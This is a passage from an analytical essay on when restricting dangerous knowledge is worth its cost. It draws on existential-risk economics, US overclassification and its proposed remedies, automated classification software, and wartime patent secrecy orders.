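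In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk, which comes from existing technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. State risk therefore accumulates for as long as the world remains at a dangerous stage.

With state risk, delay can raise the total chance of catastrophe. If a stage of technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a world that takes 50 years to reach safety has about a 5 percent chance of destroying itself first. If it takes 100 years, the chance is nearly 10 percent, and if it stays at that stage forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so give up more of it for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances. In their illustrative simulation, the chance of long-term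 survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The same reasoning can justify taking a risk to escape a dangerous stage. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launching advanced AI with a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though its estimates are very speculative.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the balls in Bostrom's urn are a transition risk. If each draw carries a fixed danger, drawing faster only brings the danger forward. If simultaneous experiments are disproportionately dangerous, speed adds to the risk. Stopping altogether would be safest if all risk came from new technologies, but risky technologies already exist, so in their 2025 revision they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter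 2PM, took this to mean that slowing down usually makes the collapse of civilization more likely, but it also quotes a passage from the revision saying that faster growth can increase transition risk.

The model mainly describes the effect of speeding up or slowing down all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes the world safer partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. They also assume that governments balance safety against consumption optimally. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to an enforcer that bans all 1,000 proposals, but a very weak one to an enforcer that bans the ten riskiest.

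A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft, objected that states, however rich they become, may develop dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. That is a serious problem for the model today, but it would be less serious if a global enforcer had ended such rivalry.

A delay can also lower risk if people use it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that concentrates on safety research before it resumes development. The scenario uses a forecasting group's estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The company could cut that chance to 8 percent while giving up 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. This result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, and existing models remain dangerous during the pause. An enforcer whose only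 task is banning could impose the pause, but someone else would have to do the research.

### The danger from the enforcer itself

A body that can ban a technology everywhere might also do permanent harm. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "world in chains" to mean a global totalitarian regime so complete that nobody could ever resist it. *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!) describes this outcome as similar to extinction because it would end humanity's potential. If so, its probability belongs on the same side of the calculation as *q*.

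How much this matters depends on the risks that the bans remove. In the example, banning the 900 safest proposals removes a 36 percent chance of extinction, which would outweigh all but a very large risk of despotism. If each proposal carried a one-in-a-million risk, banning all 900 would remove a less than 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Even a 1 percent chance that the extra surveillance led to permanent despotism would be more than ten times as large.

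In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that an international ban on advanced AI could become permanent, and describes how one delay could lead to another even if nobody feared blame. Decision-makers who are neither old nor ill would rather wait a few decades for a safer launch, and when that time comes, their successors may feel the same. He thinks competition would probably break this cycle, but a single international body would have no competitors.

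### Precaution that keeps options open

Sunstein rejects the strongest precautionary principle but defends a narrower one. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from catastrophic losses. Another is that politicians put off precautions whose costs come immediately and whose benefits come much later. Regulators may also face uncertainty, in which they cannot assign probabilities at all. The first two reasons imply that governments tend to do too little about catastrophes, so they apply less to an enforcer whose only task is to prevent catastrophes.

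Sunstein (2006) adds in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. A temporary ban on the virus machine would keep that option open. Nobody can recall the design once it spreads, but the enforcer can release it after five years of tests. If the machine's benefits would come evenly over 50 years, the wait would lose about a tenth of them.

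This protects society's choices only if the tests can change the decision. With a threshold of one in a million, five years of good results might never be enough, and the temporary ban would become permanent. Sunstein's position needs a safety standard that evidence can meet. It must also limit how many dangers it covers because, as Sunstein writes in *Paralyzing Principle*, risks lie on all sides and nobody can take precautions against all of them at once.

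### What each side has to assume

For ordinary inventions, the defender of near-zero tolerance need only count the people now alive, because *H* is already enormous compared with a few thousand lives. For a technology that might save almost everyone, the defender must also count future generations and assume that they will be safe for a very long time. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) outlines the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to the astronomical value this implies. If every century carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average, and averting one threat today would not secure billions of years. A critic who wants a higher threshold for ordinary inventions must find another limit on *H*, such as evidence that a particular technology could kill thousands of people but not everyone.

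The defender must also assume that the banned technologies are more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. The critic can win by showing that *q* is at least as large as *p* for many of the technologies the enforcer would ban, even if *p* is above zero. The size of *H* doesn't settle the dispute, because it multiplies both probabilities.

Finally, the defender needs bans that end when the evidence or the available defences improve, because Bostrom's 2003 comparison implies that delaying benefits is a small loss, but not that losing them permanently is. The critic has to show that the enforcer would keep its bans after the reasons for them had gone.

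## State secrecy in the United States

American officials have marked information secret under presidential orders since 1940. Like the enforcer, they must decide whether something could do serious harm if left unrestricted. A miss occurs when they leave information unrestricted and it helps an enemy, and a false alarm occurs when they mark something secret that people could safely have read.

### Who may mark information secret

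The current rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels of secrecy. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The information must also belong to one of eight categories. Some are narrow, such as the protection of nuclear materials, but others are as broad as foreign relations.

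An original decision creates a new secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they authorize in writing may make one, and in 2021 there were 1,491 such officials. A derivative decision repeats an existing secret in a new document. The writer copies the marking from the source or follows an agency's guide, and is not supposed to use any judgement. More than four million people have security clearances that let them see secrets, and they must mark whatever they write about those secrets.

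Classification mistakes spread when new documents reuse classified information. A document that draws on several sources stays secret for the longest period assigned to any of them. In fiscal year 2017, the government's Information Security Oversight Office counted 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. One unjustified original decision can therefore reappear in hundreds of documents whose writers have no authority to reverse it.

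The order's conditions for classifying information concern only the damage that disclosure might do. An official need not consider what the public, Congress or another agency would gain from the information. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) mention a duty to weigh the public interest as one possible reform, but they concentrate on enforcing the existing limits because officials so often ignore them.

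### One official and one doubtful paragraph

Suppose a Defense Department analyst writes a report on a friendly port, and one paragraph describes a shortage of cranes. If the paragraph were disclosed, an enemy might learn how slowly American reinforcements would arrive, and the port's owners might learn that they should buy more cranes. The analyst thinks there is a 2 percent chance that disclosure would do any harm.

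An official who wants to leave a paragraph unclassified has to check it against the relevant classification guides. In 2017 agencies had more than 2,000 guides, many of them hundreds of pages long. The guides may not settle the matter. For example, a 2005 State Department guide recommended secrecy for information about international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions". If the unclassified paragraph later helps an enemy, investigators can find out who wrote it.

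An official can mark a paragraph Secret in a moment, and normally nobody will review her decision. The marking may even help her career. A retired intelligence official told the journalist Ted Gup that papers without a secrecy marking went to the bottom of the pile and their authors' reputations suffered.

Workload gives the enforcer some reason to leave harmless things alone, but it pushes the analyst towards restriction, because permitting something takes her more time than restricting it. Former staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that, under pressure, they had marked virtually all their preliminary papers secret. An analyst under such pressure would mark a paper secret whether the chance of harm was 2 percent or 0.002 percent.

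Secrecy does burden her later, since she can discuss the paragraph only on secure systems and with people who have clearances. But her colleagues share that burden, and it comes after she has decided.

### Penalties that nobody imposes

The executive order should lead her to a different choice. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, she must leave the information open, and if the doubt is about the level, she must choose the lower one. The order forbids secrecy meant to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Officials who "knowingly, willfully, or negligently" mark information secret in breach of the order face the same possible sanctions as those who disclose a secret, including suspension without pay and removal. Agencies must also take away the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of error.

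Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate committee that no one had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly marking information secret, and that apparently no one had even lost the authority to classify information (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023). Yet the written penalties had become steadily harsher. President Nixon's 1972 order threatened a reprimand for repeated abuse, President Carter's 1978 order added suspension and removal for deliberate violations, and President Obama's order also covered negligence.

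Agencies also have no regular way to find out who marks too much as secret. The order requires them to inspect samples of their own documents, but in 2017 almost a quarter of the relevant agencies did not do so. In 1994 a government commission proposed that each agency appoint an ombudsman to sample its secret documents and identify the people responsible for errors. The government never adopted the idea. Because the chance of discovery is close to zero, a harsher written penalty would have almost no effect.

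Goitein's employer campaigns against excessive secrecy, and she could not have known of every quiet reprimand. But a single dismissal would have refuted her main claim, and earlier inquiries describe the same imbalance. In 1956 a Defense Department committee found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for protecting too much. There is less evidence on how often officials are punished for releasing too much, because these inquiries describe such punishment without counting cases.

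The rule about significant doubt has been tried more than once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, President Clinton's order contained the same sentence when he issued it in 1995. Two years later, a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan still found that officials too often used secrecy to keep the public from understanding how the government made policy.

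Some figures suggest that Obama's order had an effect. Lin (2014), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, reports that original classification decisions fell from 73,477 in fiscal year 2012 to 58,974 in 2013, while derivative ones fell from 95.2 million to 80.1 million. By 2017 the derivative count had fallen to about 49 million. Goitein partly credits the order for lower yearly numbers.

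The part of the order that seems to have helped is the requirement that agencies review all their guides within two years, rather than the rule about doubt. Agencies cancelled or merged 869 of 3,103 guides. The oversight office attributed the drop in original decisions partly to this review, which was a definite task with a deadline. But the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Reports “Impressive Strides” in Updating Classification* notes that some of the guides the Defense Department cancelled were no longer in use. Original decisions then hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. The counts are also doubtful. The office stopped collecting them after 2017 because its director found that nobody could accurately measure secrecy decisions in digital records.

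The Defense Department later had a similar experience with its space programmes. In December 2024, nearly a year after the department approved a new secrecy policy, *Despite New Policy, Space Force Remains Stymied by Classification* (Hadley, 2024) reported that classification was still hampering the Space Force.

### How much secrecy is unnecessary

Insiders have judged much government secrecy unnecessary. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council, thought that only 10 percent of classification legitimately protected secrets. In 2004 a senior Defense Department official estimated that 50 percent of classification was unnecessary. In 1970 a task force on scientific secrecy suggested that the government could perhaps cut the volume of secret technical information by as much as 90 percent.

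These estimates are the impressions of experienced people, not findings from random samples, and they don't all measure the same thing. McDaniel also attributed as much as 90 percent of secrecy to agencies protecting their turf, but that is an estimate of officials' motives, and a document that an agency hides from its rivals may still contain something an enemy could use.

Better evidence comes from agencies' reviews of particular secret documents, which anyone may request. Goitein and Shapiro found that agencies released at least part of the requested records in 92 percent of cases. By 2021 the figure was about 99 percent. But releasing one paragraph of a long document is enough to count, and many of the documents are old, so some of the secrets may have been justified when officials created them.

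If an agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Through fiscal year 2015, the panel had released more information from over 1,800 of some 2,400 documents, or about three-quarters. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Advisor's staff. They have no obvious preference for disclosure, and they were reviewing material that an agency had just decided to keep secret.

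The panel's record is therefore the strongest sign that an agency judging its own secrets is too cautious. It can't be used to estimate how often the whole government classifies documents without justification, because requesters choose documents that interest them and appeal only when they think they have a chance. If officials classified 49 million documents and only a few thousand of those classifications were unjustified, a determined group of historians could still win most of its appeals.

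Congress sought a more representative picture through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required the inspector general (internal watchdog) of every agency that creates secrets to examine over-classification twice, by 2013 and by 2016. The largest of these audits was the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013). Its staff examined 1,260 secret documents and 342 guides, and interviewed 21 officials who made original classification decisions and 129 who made derivative ones.

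They found "some instances" of overclassification but gave no rate in their summary. National policy did not define overclassification, so they used the oversight office's definition, which is marking information secret when it does not meet the order's standards. This test ignores the lost benefits of disclosure, so a secret passes it even if disclosure would do only slight damage and a great deal of public good.

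The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objects that the Inspector General's audit studied how officials applied markings but largely neglected what they were hiding and why. Seventy percent of the documents had discrepancies such as faulty markings, and every email the auditors reviewed contained an error. But an error such as a missing line about who marked a document is not evidence that the document should have been public.

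Other audits have the same weakness. Justice Department auditors found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, according to Courthouse News. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General sampled 49 documents but lacked the clearances to check the sources of 33, and found no mistakes in the other 16. The second round of audits did not correct this weakness at the Defense Department, where the Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) examined whether the department had carried out the first audit's recommendations.

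All this makes it very likely that American officials overclassify, but the share of classified documents that should not be secret is unknown. An audit could measure it by giving a random sample of these documents to reviewers who had all the necessary clearances, did not work for the agency concerned and had to judge whether each secret deserved protection.

### Why old secrets last

The fourth premise of the argument against the enforcer is that nothing later corrects its false alarms. American secrets, however, have expiry dates. The normal limit is 10 years, which an official can extend to 25. At 25 years, most information should become public automatically, even if no one has reviewed it.

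Every agency with an interest in a classified document reviews it in turn before release. If reviewers find a single word that is exempt from release, they often keep the whole document secret until the next review, usually when the document is 50 years old. Between 2010 and 2017, reviewers released between 41 and 55 percent of what they examined. In 2012 an advisory board estimated that one intelligence agency would need two million employees to keep up with its records.

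Requests and appeals correct mistakes more reliably, but someone has to know enough to ask for a document, and the appeals panel has a large and growing backlog. The premise is therefore too strong for American secrecy, because some mistakes do get corrected, though either decades late or only in documents that someone requested.

### Other reasons for marking too much

Fear of blame is only one possible cause of secrecy. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to conceal radiation experiments on people by marking documents about them secret if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Erwin Griswold argued for the government in 1971 against publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He later wrote that the people who marked documents secret worried mainly about embarrassment.

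The Defense Department's auditors disagreed with Griswold. They did not believe that any of the overclassification they found had concealed lawbreaking or prevented embarrassment. They also said it had not delayed the release of information that needed no protection, which seems to contradict their finding of overclassification unless they meant that nobody had caused such delays on purpose. Griswold and the auditors could both be right about what they saw, because he had worked on a highly controversial political case while they sampled routine documents.

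Habit and haste explain the silliest secrets better than concealment or fear do. So does a classification guide vague enough to cover anything about foreign relations. Until 1958, the Navy kept secret a report on shark attacks that included an article from a museum's magazine. In 2006, an American diplomat attended a wedding in the Russian republic of Dagestan, and the cable describing it included a Confidential paragraph on local wedding customs. Revealing those customs would probably not have led to an inquiry.

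Rivalry between agencies is another cause. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher level of secrecy so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. Lin adds an economic explanation, that people overuse secrecy because choosing it costs them nothing.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. But when officials face no penalty for a false alarm, even a weak reason can be enough, whether they want to save ten minutes, impress a superior or hide a blunder. Secrecy is therefore stronger evidence that false alarms go unpunished than that fear of misses drives the excess, since many officials would still mark too much if they stopped fearing leaks.

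### When secrecy caused a miss

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and excessive division of information among agencies. Before the attacks, the CIA failed to tell the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States and that another had obtained a visa. Commission member Richard Ben-Veniste later testified that the failure to share information was the most important reason the government did not detect the plot.

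This is a real example of *q*, the danger that a restriction itself creates. Officials withheld information from their colleagues to protect the country, and doing so made the country less safe.

The finding has limits. The CIA had good reason to keep secret from the public what it knew about the hijackers, but it failed by also hiding this from the FBI. Better marking alone might not have led the CIA to share it, and no one can be sure that the FBI would have stopped the attacks if it had known.

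The commission also remarked, "No one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information." Over-classification drew public attention only after a catastrophe and a national inquiry, and that attention focused on the danger. As Courthouse News noted, the 2010 Act mentioned public access in passing but mostly called for more communication between agencies. Congress was responding much more to the threats that agencies had missed because of secrecy than to what the public had lost.

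Overclassification weakens the protection of real secrets too. When officials know that much of what they handle is harmless, they take less care with all of it. The Defense Department's 1956 committee compared the problem to Prohibition, when Americans ignored a law they did not respect. Unnecessary secrets also require more people to have clearances, which makes it more likely that one of them will be careless or disloyal. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who made two of the largest leaks in the Defense Department's history, both said they acted partly because the government was wrongly withholding the information.

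Snowden's leak also revealed that the National Security Agency had, as a precaution, been secretly collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk since soon after the 2001 attacks. Once the programme was public, an independent oversight board found that it had made no concrete difference in any terrorism investigation, and Congress ended it in 2015. Secrecy had kept most of the people who might have questioned the programme from knowing about it.

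### Audits and rewards

Goitein and Shapiro propose to deter false alarms in classification. Officials would fill in a short electronic form explaining each decision to classify. Inspectors general would spot-audit individual officials and later re-audit those who had classified too much. Repeated bad results would bring mandatory and increasingly serious consequences for the official, the managers and the agency.

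Officials who create new secrets average fewer than one original decision a week, so having to explain each one in writing would not be a heavy burden. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, has partly adopted this practice. Since 2017, its guide has had to state why each item is secret, what damage disclosure would do, and how staff can discuss it without revealing the secret.

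Auditing derivative decisions is harder because there are so many. The Defense Department's auditors took about a year to examine 1,260 documents, roughly one for every 39,000 derivative decisions the whole government made in 2017. If the odds of an audit were that low, only an enormous penalty would worry officials. Audits would work better if they focused on people who mark unusually large amounts of material and the auditors had the right clearances.

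Goitein and Shapiro would also protect people who left information unmarked when their guidance was ambiguous. This would reduce the penalty for a miss, but an official who risks nothing by a false alarm would still mark anything doubtful. The protection becomes useful when a false alarm also has consequences for the official, or when the protection is so complete that an honest mistake has none.

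The government could find classification mistakes without a large staff of auditors by rewarding people who point them out. The executive order already encourages people with access to a secret to challenge its classification, and forbids retaliation against them. Goitein and Shapiro would allow anonymous challenges and pay a small sum for each successful one. The 2010 Act permits cash awards for using the secrecy system responsibly, so the idea has some basis in law.

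Paying readers to complain would partly replace the complaints that restrain officials in Prendergast's model. The owners of the port in the example can't complain about a paragraph they have never seen. A colleague with a clearance can, but has little reason to annoy the analyst without payment. A small payment, however, may not outweigh the awkwardness of accusing a co-worker, even anonymously.

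### Charging for secrets

Lin would charge offices for each word they classify. He divides the $11.6 billion that the classification system cost in fiscal year 2013 by about 80 million classification decisions, or $145 each. If a typical decision covers a 40-word paragraph, a Secret word costs about $3.60. He assumes that Top Secret words are ten times as valuable, so he charges $36 each. An office would pay $8,820 for a report with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret ones, and nothing for the report's unclassified words.

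Each office would receive a budget for producing secret documents, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of its total funds. An office that spent less could keep some or all of the difference for other work. A program would calculate the price of each draft, so the analyst would know that marking her paragraph would cost her office about $145.

This would discourage officials from marking everything out of habit, but it would do much less to stop them from marking out of fear. If her office would pay $1 million to avoid the scandal of a leak, it would still mark any paragraph with more than about a 0.015 percent chance of causing that scandal. The charge would have to be more than $20,000 for the office to leave a paragraph with a 2 percent chance unmarked.

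Lin's scheme also charges the same for a vital secret as for a foolish one. He accepts that software cannot tell which secrets are legitimate, so he would keep audits and reviews of guides. A reviewer of an earlier draft worried that analysts would save money by leaving useful details out of their reports, which could obstruct the sharing that the 9/11 Commission wanted. Lin replies that shorter reports are often better, and that any loss would be small compared with the gain from freely shared information. He proposes a trial in a few offices, which could test whether he is right.

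His second scheme would require an office to release older secret documents before creating a new one. The older documents would have to be worth, say, ten times as much as the new one on the same scale. Documents close to their expiry date would count for less, so one with 5 years left out of 25 would count for a fifth of its full value. An office couldn't gain by inventing harmless secrets and releasing them later, because creating each one would require ten times the credit it brought when released.

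This tax is the only one of these proposals that gives officials a selfish reason to reconsider their old decisions. The ten-to-one rate could not last, however, because an office with a real need for a new secret would eventually have no old ones left to release. An office in a hurry might also release something that was still dangerous. Goitein supports a simpler limit, under which almost all secrets would expire on a fixed date without review. She would make exceptions for the identities of confidential sources and the key designs of weapons of mass destruction.

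### Automated marking

In August 2026 the Air Force asked companies for ideas for its Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, software meant to manage secrecy markings from their creation to their removal. It wants the system because manual methods are too slow for sharing data in military operations, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. In its notice, the Air Force blamed the existing process for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and put the Defense Department's backlog of paper records at about 140 million pages.

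Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that in October the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of ACME within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original decisions. In late November, the Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout had begun.

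Software could remove some of the causes of overclassification. It can read every classification guide in seconds, so leaving a paragraph unclassified would no longer take more work than marking it, and it could review backlogs of old records too large for human staff. In 2023, Goitein recommended automation for derivative decisions and for releasing old documents, but she thought original decisions needed human judgement. ACME's planned role includes original decisions, where she expected automation to fail.

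Officials with careers to protect still approve the program's settings. If they fear a leak more than an unnecessary secret, they can set it to mark every doubtful paragraph as secret, and it will do so far more consistently than the analyst did. A program trained on past markings would also learn the excesses in them. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the vast majority of information might not be very sensitive, but warned that AI could produce mistakes faster. These could include failures to protect real secrets, because an enemy might work one out by combining many releases that are harmless on their own. The trial would be more informative if the department had independent reviewers check a random sample of both what ACME marks secret and what it leaves open.

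## Patents ordered secret in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress gave the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) the power to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not disclose the invention or obtain a patent until the office lifted the order. Researchers can trace these inventions, unlike secret government documents, because patent examiners record which earlier patents a new one resembles. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these records to measure how much later invention the orders prevented.

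### One vote to impose, four to lift

A patent examiner read each application and forwarded any that seemed related to national defence to reviewers from four agencies: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities to do research for the war. As soon as one agency recommended secrecy, the patent office ordered it. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

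An order had no expiry date, and the applicant could not appeal. An agency that wanted to lift one needed the other three to agree, which took two to six months. In April 1945, Paul Stoutenburgh wrote to OSRD's director, Vannevar Bush, about a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in force. Of the 4,837 orders in OSRD's surviving records, only 311 are recorded as lifted. The War Production Board was more active. In 1944 it reviewed the 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy, and by September 1945 nearly all of the resulting orders had ended.

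A reviewer at the Board wrote that he had asked whether each invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. Neither question concerns the benefits lost through secrecy. The applicants knew what they were losing, but they had little means of making the reviewers consider it. They could sue for payment if the government used the invention, but only after they received a patent. Defence agencies could compensate them for the damage an order caused, but the law did not require it.

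### What the voting rule does to impartial officials

These rules can produce overclassification even if no official fears blame. Suppose that secrecy is justified when the chance of serious harm is above 5 percent, and that four impartial reviewers put the chance for a new radio valve at 1, 2, 3 and 6 percent. Their average is 3 percent, so if all four are equally well informed, the office should publish. But the reviewer who estimated 6 percent recommends secrecy, and her vote alone is enough to impose the order and to block any later attempt to lift it. The outcome depends on the highest of the four estimates, which will usually be too high even if each reviewer is right on average.

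Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applications are dangerous to publish and that each reviewer, working independently, misjudges one application in ten.

| Who can impose secrecy | Safe inventions made secret (of 950) | Dangerous inventions published (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 95 | 5 |
| Any two of four reviewers | 50 | 0.2 |
| Any one of four reviewers | 327 | 0.005 |

Requiring two votes produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring one vote instead of two adds 277 false alarms and prevents 0.18 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

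The rule for lifting orders preserves many of these mistakes. If all four reviewers looked at the 327 safe inventions again and made new, independent errors, about 112 would stay secret because at least one reviewer would object to their release. If the reviewers who were wrong the first time kept to their opinion, all 327 would stay secret.

The wartime reviewers were not fully independent, because they often deferred to one another and especially to the armed services. If three of them always followed the fourth, the results would be the same as with a single reviewer. The reviewers also differed in expertise. A petroleum engineer might be the only one who could see why a refining method mattered to the enemy, and then the highest estimate would also be the best informed.

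### Eleven thousand orders and their sudden end

The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. The orders were concentrated in a few fields. In each field's peak year for secrecy, the office made secret 71 percent of the cryptography applications that eventually became patents, 61 percent of those on radar and 62 percent of those on synthetic resins and rubber.

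On August 30, 1945, the patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, met with the agencies to discuss lifting the secrecy orders quickly. War Department officials wanted some inventions to stay secret, so the agencies were given 90 days to list exceptions. All other orders ended on November 30. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

This reversed the usual procedure, since an invention now became public unless an agency asked to keep it secret. It shows that a government can undo thousands of restrictions within months, but the agencies agreed only when the war that had justified the orders ended.

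### Long secrecy against short

A simple comparison of secret patents with published ones would hide any damage from secrecy, because the reviewers had picked important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. In the threshold formula, the inventions with the largest *H* often also had the largest *B*.

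Gross instead relied on the fact that most orders ended at about the same time. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, adjusting for whether reviewers had considered a patent for secrecy. If secrecy itself suppresses later invention, secret patents from 1940 should do worst in this comparison and those from 1945 best. Gross left out the patents of the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret after 1945.

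The method would mislead if reviewers had become more selective during the war, because the later secret patents would then have been better inventions to begin with. The records suggest that reviewers became, if anything, less selective. They ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945. As a further check, the patents they considered and cleared show no comparable change from 1940 to 1945.

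### Firms that left their fields

To measure the effect on firms, Gross looked at patent owners that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one secrecy order in that field during it. He checked whether those with a larger share of their wartime applications made secret were less likely to file any patent in that field afterwards. The table gives the estimated change in that likelihood, in percentage points, for a firm whose wartime applications in the field all became secret, compared with one that had almost none made secret.

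| | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Firms without OSRD contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |

The estimates for all firms have a margin of error of about 17 points. Most of the effect came from firms that had more than three-quarters of their applications in a field ordered secret. Firms with OSRD contracts showed no clear change, perhaps because the government was still a customer for their inventions.

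Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts this explains the result, because earlier research suggests large firms would switch fastest, whereas small firms changed the most. Rebuilding a laboratory's expertise is expensive, which may be why firms did not return to their old fields when the orders ended. They may also have stayed away because Congress made the secrecy system permanent in 1951.

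### A missing generation of inventions

Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than similar patents that reviewers had cleared, while those filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely. Gross uses the difference of 13 points to estimate how much long secrecy reduced a patent's chance of being cited, compared with short secrecy. Secret patents from 1945 also received more citations in total, relative to similar patents, than those from 1940. Gross gives the ratio as 1.65 in his text and 1.77 in his table. There is no such pattern among the patents of OSRD's contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers.

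The loss was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and Gross found no clear difference in those filed five or more years after. Inventors did not permanently forget the secret inventions, but the improvements that others would have made in the first few years seem never to have appeared.

The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so citations by patents granted earlier are missing. Gross therefore also traced new technical words from patent titles. Words that first appeared in secret patents filed in 1940 turned up in about 60 percent fewer later titles than comparable words did, but there was no such gap for words from 1943 and 1944. This supports the citation results, but it rests on fewer than 100 words from secret patents.

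Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles, 45 of which came from secret patents. None of the 45 appeared in the 1944 catalogue, though about four would have if secrecy had made no difference. One appeared in 1946. By the 1955–56 edition there were six, or 13 percent, close to the 15 percent for the other terms. The gap came mainly from other companies' inventions, which Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy. Customers may not have lost much, since other products could have done the same job.

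### Whether the secrecy was worth its cost

The orders also appear to have worked, so none of this proves that the patent office kept too much secret. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than new words from published ones. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed high. Other wartime security measures were also in force, so the orders may not have been the only reason the words didn't spread sooner. We also can't tell from word counts what Germany or Japan would have done with the information, and without an estimate of that harm nobody can say whether preventing it justified the loss of inventions.

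Contemporaries thought that officials were generally careful to issue orders only for compelling reasons. This judgement comes from a letter in the War Production Board's own records, so it may be generous, but the surviving files also contain about 19,000 applications that reviewers considered and cleared. At the August 1945 meeting, representatives of several agencies also feared that a peacetime programme would drive invention underground and slow technological progress.

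The total loss may also have been modest. OSRD's contractors, whose inventions show no measurable loss of citations, owned between 60 and 80 percent of the secret patents. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, although Gross had no suitable comparison group to show how fast they would have grown without secrecy. Some of the missing follow-on inventions might have been useful to an enemy, in which case preventing them was part of the purpose.

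An enforcer's bans would probably prevent more benefit per invention than these orders did, because nobody may use a banned technology. The government could still use a secret invention, and its owner might be able to use it privately.

### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

Congress replaced the wartime law with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which still applies. An order now lasts one year unless the agency that requested it renews it, and applicants can appeal. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications. The wartime rate was roughly 200 times as high.

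Peace, rather than the new rules, may explain most of the fall in secrecy orders. The patent office had almost stopped issuing them by the summer of 1945, six years before the Act. A single agency can still impose secrecy, because the patent commissioner must issue an order whenever the head of one interested agency decides that publication would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The rule for imposing secrecy has therefore hardly changed, while the number of inventions that agencies consider dangerous has fallen.

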